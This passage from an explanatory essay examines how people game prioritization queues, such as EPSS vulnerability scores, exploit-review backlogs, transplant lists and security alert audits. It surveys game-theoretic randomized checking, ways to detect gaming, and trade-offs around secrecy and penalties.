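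Ikar reports that the flaw's predicted probability rose from 0.1 to 0.14. These figures are almost certainly percentages, because a probability of 0.1 would already have put the flaw near the top of the list. Only about 7% of flaws scored 0.088 or higher when Jacobs and colleagues tested the system. The estimated risk therefore rose only from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 700. Such a small change could move the flaw past a tenth of the list, or more than 20,000 other flaws, because most flaws have tiny scores that are close together.

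It probably wouldn't have changed which flaws anyone fixed. Companies fix about 15% of their open flaws in a month on average, and one strategy that Jacobs and colleagues describe covers only flaws with a probability of at least 36%. A flaw in the middle of the list is far from either cut-off.

A test on one flaw can show that this manipulation is possible, but not how large the effect usually is or how long it lasts. Because Ikar used both posts and an empty repository, the test also can't separate their effects. He acknowledges that something else could have changed the score, but notes that it had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. A stronger test would take several dozen flaws, plant evidence about a random half, and compare the two groups. Ikar works for Morphisec, which sells its own product for prioritizing flaws and therefore benefits if a free alternative looks unreliable.

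EPSS has changed twice since then. Version 4 came out on March 17, 2025, according to Infosecurity Europe's *How Organisations Can Benefit from Integrating EPSS v4*. Empirical Security, which supports the system, says in *Introducing EPSS v4* that it added mentions from hundreds of web sources and removed a handful that had stopped updating. With more sources, a single fake mention matters less, but a manipulator has more places to plant one.

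Version 5 followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes a better classifier for published exploit code. The classifier might now recognize an empty file as worthless. The company also reports a 23% improvement in ranking exploited flaws above others, but that comparison didn't involve planted evidence. Neither announcement mentions Ikar's test or manipulation, so it is unclear whether the trick would still work.

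### Keeping an item low

Attackers would usually prefer defenders to ignore the flaws they plan to exploit. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that if enough companies relied on EPSS, attackers might switch to flaws with low scores. In 2023, the researchers knew of no sign that this was happening.

*Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) describes an accidental drop in the score of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw, under version 2 of EPSS. The score fell by more than 30 percentage points when a module for exploiting the flaw disappeared from public view in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security. It recovered about 25 days later, when the module returned. The flaw had not changed in the meantime, and people were still publishing new exploit code for it on GitHub.

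Parla doesn't suggest that anyone removed the module to influence the score. Removing other people's evidence is also much harder than creating a GitHub repository. But the change in score was far larger than the one Ikar produced, and it affected an important flaw.

In many other queues, the adversary writes the whole item. Someone posting a threat can choose vague words, and a fraudster can split one large claim into several ordinary ones. If this works, the items stay near the bottom of the queue, where reviewers are least likely to look. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that this kind of gaming is rare.

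### Fake exploit code and flooded reviewers

Ikar's empty repository would now be one of many. The security company VulnCheck employs people to check published exploit code before adding it to a database. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher reports that the team reviewed about 20,000 exploits and write-ups in 2025 and 17,800 by mid-August 2026, roughly 40% more per month.

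The share of GitHub repositories that the team accepted fell from about 51% to 45%. The most common reason for rejection was that a repository contained no exploit. Many of these repositories were AI-written summaries or empty placeholders. The second most common reason was fake code written by AI. Peterson found that a working exploit for a well-known flaw almost always attracts many such imitations.

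The growth in volume adds more work than the falling acceptance rate. At an acceptance rate of 51%, reviewers have to open about 2.0 repositories to find each good one, and at 45% they have to open 2.2. VulnCheck doesn't publish its waiting times, but if reviewers had been busy 70% of the time, 40% more work would raise that to 98%, and by the queueing formula the average wait under FIFO would be 21 times as long.

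This pattern has been measured, but by a company that sells checked exploit data and so has a reason to emphasize how much of the rest is junk. Peterson thinks people publish the fakes to spread disinformation, gain status or improve their résumés, so it isn't clear that they mean to attack the queue. Whatever the motive, the fakes make genuine exploits wait longer for review, and an attacker could use the same method to bury one with little effort.

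Fake repositories can also distort rankings directly. According to Peterson, many commercial security products treat any exploit repository on GitHub as a sign of risk without checking what it contains. A flaw with many junk AI-written repositories could then rank above a more dangerous one with fewer, without anyone intending it.

### Transplant lists and the four-hour target

People gamed queues long before AI ranked them. Until 2002, American patients waiting for a liver could get higher priority if they were in intensive care. A new score based on blood tests then removed this advantage. Afterwards, fewer of these patients were put in intensive care, and the drop was largest in areas where several hospitals competed for livers. Doctors had apparently been admitting some patients to intensive care partly to move them up the list.

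In 2018, the US began giving patients on certain temporary heart pumps high priority for heart transplants, and doctors began using those pumps much more often. Some of these patients surely needed them, so we can't tell from the increase alone how many doctors were responding to the ranking. Unlike a false subject line, an unnecessary pump can injure the patient it is meant to help. It also moves other patients down the waiting list, which gives their doctors a reason to do the same.

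In the 2000s, the English health service set a target for hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Hospital records showed a spike in departures in the last few minutes before the deadline. The target gave hospitals a reason to deal with a patient who had waited three hours and fifty minutes before a sicker patient who had arrived an hour ago.

The spike in departures just before the deadline could come from faster treatment as well as from gaming. The target was meant to make staff work faster as the deadline approached, and a patient treated at 3:55 instead of 5:00 is better off. Staff are gaming the target if they move a patient to a nearby ward only to meet it, and the patient is still waiting for treatment there. Both patients look the same in a record of departure times, so telling them apart requires knowing when treatment began.

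## Deterring and detecting gaming

A fixed review order is easy to exploit when reviewers can't get through the whole list. An adversary only has to learn which items nobody reaches and make their own look similar. If reviewers check some items at random, the adversary can't be sure of going unchecked, and reviewers can use game theory to work out how often to check each kind of item.

### A game with two kinds of attack

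Suppose an attacker makes one attack a day, either type A or type B. The attacker gains 10 units from an undetected type A attack, 6 from an undetected type B attack, and nothing from a detected one. The defender can check for only one type a day. If the defender always checks for A, the more harmful type, the attacker switches to B and gains 6 units every time.

If the defender checks for A with probability p and for B the rest of the time, the attacker gains 10(1 − p) on average from attack A and 6p from attack B. The attacker will pick the attack with the larger average gain, so the defender does best by making the two gains equal, which happens when p is 0.625.

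| Defender's policy | Average gain from A | Average gain from B | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Always check B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Check each half the time | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Check A 62.5% of the time | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The attacker mustn't be able to predict the day's check. If the defender checked A for five days and then B for three, an attacker who knew the schedule would always use the unchecked type and gain an average of 7.5, which is worse for the defender than always checking A.

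In a queue, "checking" an item means reaching it in time to prevent the harm. Even if reviewers eventually read everything, an attacker can gain from the delay.

### Random orders and caps

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to security alerts. In its model, staff investigate all the alerts of one type, then all those of the next, until they run out of time. The defender picks the order at random, using probabilities chosen to minimize the damage from the attacker's best response.

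The attacker knows those probabilities but not which order the defender will draw. Laszka and colleagues base this assumption on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An attacker could, for instance, buy the same software.

They tested the model on logs of staff opening patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where there were 863,989 alerts over five weekdays. Typical triggers were an employee sharing a surname with the patient or living nearby. Finding the best probabilities takes a lot of computation, so they limited the test to three departments and 12 patients. A faster, approximate method came very close to the best result. But they compared it only with the exact solution, so the test doesn't show how much better a random order is than a fixed one.

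In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) made that comparison using later records from the same hospital. They also added a cap on the time spent on each type of alert, so that one common type can't use up the whole day. Their model has many potential snoopers instead of one attacker. Each observes the audit policy, then chooses a record to open or decides not to snoop, and anyone caught receives a penalty.

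The hospital averaged about 420 alerts a day across seven types. If privacy officers could check 90 a day and always started with the types of snooping that benefit the snooper most, the top four types, which average 91 alerts a day, would use up their checks on a typical day. Nobody would then check the lower-ranked alerts about employees opening a co-worker's record. This kind of fixed order did very poorly in the tests. With random orders and well-chosen caps, 90 checks a day were enough to make snooping unprofitable for every simulated employee.

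The penalty makes deterrence possible. In the two-attack game, suppose the attacker also loses 8 units when caught. If the defender checks A 56.25% of the time, the attacker loses an average of 0.125 units with either attack, so a rational attacker gives up.

Real snoopers may not be so rational, and few employees know their employer's audit policy in detail. The researchers also chose the gains and penalties themselves and say they don't know how sensitive the results are to those values. The comparison with a fixed order is therefore more convincing than the figure of 90 checks.

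### A policy that learns from a simulated attacker

In both models, the defender plans for one period at a time. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) assumes a stronger attacker, who sees every waiting alert and every past inspection and can change tactics from one period to the next. The attacker also knows the defender's randomized policy, but not the result of the current random draw.

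The defender's policy is a neural network that divides the available checks among alert types based on how many alerts of each type are waiting. To train it, the researchers had a simulated attacker learn the best reply to the defender's current mix of policies, while the defender learned the best reply to the attacker's. They added both replies to the pool, calculated the best mix for each side, and repeated the process until neither side could do noticeably better, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

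One experiment used Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection program, on recorded traffic containing seven kinds of attack. To imitate a larger network, the researchers multiplied the false alerts by 100, to about 92,000 every half hour. In the main tests, the defender could check around 1,000. The learned policy's losses were about 50% lower than those from dividing the checks evenly among alert types. Dividing them evenly was much better than following Suricata's own priorities.

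In the study's data, Suricata's order failed because its top-priority types produced about 48,000 false alerts every half hour, which used up all 1,000 checks. Four of the seven attacks triggered only lower-priority alerts, so the defender would never have caught them.

The learned policy can also account for how many alerts each attack triggers. A password-guessing attack set off 1,230 alerts of a type that averaged 7,200 false ones, so checking 20 alerts of that type at random would catch the attack about 96% of the time. An attack on a website set off only six alerts, among about 1,600 false ones of the same type, so 20 random checks would catch it about 7% of the time.

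A second experiment dealt with credit card fraud. The learned policy's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of the alternatives, which included the models from 2017 and 2018. Those two models sometimes did worse than an even split because they didn't allow for an attacker who adapts over time. But when the attacker went for the most valuable frauds, the 2018 model beat the learned policy by 8% to 13%, so preparing for a very clever adversary can increase losses when the real one is less clever.

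The defender also has to know in advance which attacks exist and which alerts each one triggers. Tong and colleagues found that misjudging the attacker's resources did little harm, raising losses by about 5% in the intrusion test. A new kind of attack would be a harder challenge for the defense.

### Newer work and use in practice

*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) replaced the learning algorithm with one that explores more widely, which reduced losses by a further 3% to 30% on the same two datasets. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three ways of choosing alerts when analysts' time is limited and found that they put largely different alerts first. Using several methods together might therefore make it harder for an attacker to stay low in every ranking.

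Yan and colleagues cite deployed systems that randomize schedules for security at Los Angeles International Airport and for US Coast Guard patrols, but the evidence for alert queues comes from simulations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies and found that only nine used real operational data or a deployed system. Two of the 26 studies on prioritization did, and neither is one of the models above. Tests against attackers who adapt were rare. Companies may use randomized checks without saying so, but there is no good public evidence of how well these policies work in a live alert queue.

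### When everyone can pay to look better

Most people who try to move up a queue are applicants, customers or patients competing for a limited number of early places, not attackers. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) models this competition using college admissions. In the model, applicants differ in skill and can raise their scores through effort, but the number of places is fixed.

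When the same amount of effort is equally hard for everyone, effort doesn't change who gets in. More skilled applicants need less effort to reach any score, so they stay ahead, and everyone else works harder to keep their place. The school gains because it values higher scores, but applicants as a group are worse off by the effort they put in.

Randomizing a reward reduces the effort people put into getting it. Suppose a school has room for 20% of applicants. It could admit the top 20%, or give everyone in the top 40% an even chance. The second policy halves the value of getting above the cut-off, so people will do less to get there. The paper's formulas and example functions imply that effort uses up about 65% of the total value of the places under the first policy, about 39% under the second, and none under a pure lottery.

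Applicants as a group therefore do best under a pure lottery. The school usually does best by admitting the top scorers, but Liu and colleagues found cases where it did better with three tiers that had different chances of admission.

Applicants with more resources gain from the competition. If tutoring makes one group's effort more productive, some of its members will overtake equally skilled people from the other group. Randomizing narrows this gap. In a complaints queue, the advantage might go to people who write well or can pay someone to write for them.

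The case for reducing the reward is stronger for a queue than for college admissions, because studying may teach an applicant something, while adding a false deadline to an email is pure waste. But in a queue, giving the top 40% an even chance of a quick review would make half of the most urgent items wait. It is safer to randomize only among items with similar scores and to send obvious emergencies straight to the front.

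### Items bunched just above a cut-off

Randomizing makes gaming less rewarding, but it doesn't show whether anyone is gaming the system. One sign of gaming is an unusually large number of items that only just qualify for priority. Suppose a help desk gives priority to tickets scoring 70 or more, and each score near 70 normally gets about 100 tickets a month. If 160 tickets score exactly 70 and only 60 score 69, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, which would typically change the monthly count for one score by about 10.

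The scoring rule could cause the bunching. If it adds 20 points whenever a ticket mentions an outage, many tickets may get the same score. Staff who enter scores by hand may round up to 70. Honest effort can also cause bunching. In Liu and colleagues' example, all the successful applicants get the same score because each does just enough to stay ahead of those below the cut-off.

To narrow down the explanation, the help desk could move the cut-off to 73 without announcing it. If the bunch stays at 70, it probably comes from the scoring rule. If it moves to 73, someone is aiming for the cut-off, which means senders or staff can find out where it is. Reviewers who can't see the scores could then compare the bunched tickets with older ones that had the same score. If the new ones are clearly less urgent, gaming is a likely explanation.

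### High-ranked items that turn out to be minor

If people exaggerate, reviewers should find more minor items near the top of the list. Suppose reviewers check 200 high-ranked items each week and normally judge 60 of them to be minor. By chance alone, the number would exceed 73 in about one week a year, so one such week is weak evidence of exaggeration, but several in a row would be worth investigating.

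The share can also rise because fewer items are urgent. In the earlier example with 500 urgent items among 10,000, 55% of the flagged items aren't urgent. If only 250 items are urgent the next month and the prioritizer is just as accurate, that share rises to about 71%, even though nobody has exaggerated anything. The share can also rise if new reviewers have stricter standards or a manager lowers the cut-off.

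A random sample of all items, including low-ranked ones, would show whether real urgency has fallen. Having the same reviewers judge some old items again would show whether their standards have changed.

### Sudden changes in features that are cheap to fake

Some features are very easy to fake, such as the word "urgent" or, as in the EPSS test, a few posts about a software flaw. Others, such as a customer's payment history, are much harder. Gaming should affect the easily faked features more. If the share of tickets mentioning an outage rises from 4% to 12% while the company's own monitoring shows no more outages than usual, someone should read a sample of those tickets.

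Software can monitor for such changes. Ndichu and colleagues list several common drift detectors, which raise an alarm when recent data no longer resemble earlier data. These tools don't show why the data changed. A redesigned form, a news story, a cold spell or a popular AI writing assistant could trigger an alarm.

Honest people who learn to describe their needs better are likely to cause many false alarms. A tenant who used to write "heating issue" may learn that "no heat since Friday, and we have a baby" gets a higher rank. If both details are true, the tenant deserves that rank. A tenants' group that gives this advice to hundreds of people could cause a sudden change in requests that looks like a coordinated attack.

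Reviewers' findings can help distinguish exaggeration from better descriptions. Exaggeration should increase the share of high-ranked items that prove minor, while better descriptions should leave it unchanged or reduce it. Better descriptions can still disadvantage tenants who never heard the advice. Asking everyone the same questions, such as how long the heat has been off and whether young children live in the home, would help those tenants too.

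All these signs are better at catching people who push items up than people who keep them down. A fraudster may split a large claim so that each part falls just below the threshold for review, so a cluster of claims there can also be a sign of gaming. Otherwise, the way to find items that someone has deliberately kept low is to check some low-ranked items at random.

### Facts the sender can't change

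The strongest evidence comes from records the sender doesn't control. A landlord's temperature sensor can support a report of no heat, and a company's server logs can support a report of an outage. Ndichu and colleagues describe a similar approach in R-CAID, a system that detects attacks by tracing computer activity back to a root cause the attacker can't alter. Its AUROC was 0.99 in ordinary tests and 0.94 against attackers who knew how it worked.

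Even good records will contradict some honest reports. The boiler may be running while one apartment's radiator is broken, or the sensor may be faulty. When lying is rare, these cases can outnumber the lies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 urgent reports are false, and a check contradicts 90% of the false reports and 5% of the honest ones. It will contradict 18 false reports and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the reports it contradicts are honest.

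A mismatch should therefore prompt a question or a quick check, not an automatic drop in rank. A missing record shouldn't count against anyone either, because people in older buildings or with less access to healthcare will have fewer records to support them.

### Publishing the criteria or hiding them

Publishing the criteria helps honest people explain what matters and challenge mistakes, but it also helps dishonest people know what to fake. Hiding the criteria makes casual gaming harder, though determined adversaries can send test items and observe the results, and insiders will know the criteria anyway. Secrecy could confuse honest newcomers more than it stops people from gaming the system.

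Secrecy matters less when the checks are random. In the two-attack game, a defender who always checks A has good reason to hide it, because an attacker who doesn't know might try A and gain nothing. A defender who checks A 62.5% of the time can announce that figure and needs to hide only what they will check today, because an attacker who knows the figure still can't gain more than 3.75 on average.

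Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows less can only do worse against their policy, so some secrecy is still useful as long as safety doesn't depend on it. A sensible compromise is to publish the kinds of need that receive priority and the evidence that supports them, while keeping exact weights, cut-offs and upcoming checks private. A criterion that would become useless if published, such as a bonus for the word "urgent", probably shouldn't have much weight.

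### Penalties and real emergencies

In Yan and colleagues' model, penalties deter attackers and apply only to people who knowingly break the rules. But in many queues, it is hard to tell someone who lied from someone who was worried and turned out to be wrong.

Suppose a patient with chest pain thinks there is a 5% chance that it is serious. If a prompt review is worth 100 units when the problem is serious and nothing otherwise, asking for one is worth 5 units on average. A penalty of 8 units for every false alarm would take away 7.6 units on average, so the patient would be better off staying silent. If 20 such patients stayed silent, one of them would probably have a serious problem.

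A penalty meant only for misconduct can also discourage legitimate behavior. Hospitals give staff broad access to records because nobody can predict which patients they will need to treat. If nurses fear an investigation every time they open a colleague's record, they might hesitate to open it when that colleague collapses at work.

Penalties should therefore require evidence of deliberate deception, such as a forged document or the same false claim made repeatedly after a warning. The system could ignore the sender's own "urgent" label for a while but still use other evidence of need to rank them. Medical emergencies and threats of violence should be exempt from this penalty, since someone could die if one were wrongly ignored.

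Organizations can also reduce what people gain by exaggerating. A nurse could spend two minutes on every message marked urgent, then return the minor ones to their usual place in the queue. Exaggerating would gain someone only a quick look, and people with real emergencies would get help without fearing punishment for a mistake. If exaggeration became common, these checks would take too much time, and the nurse would need a faster way to screen messages or more help.
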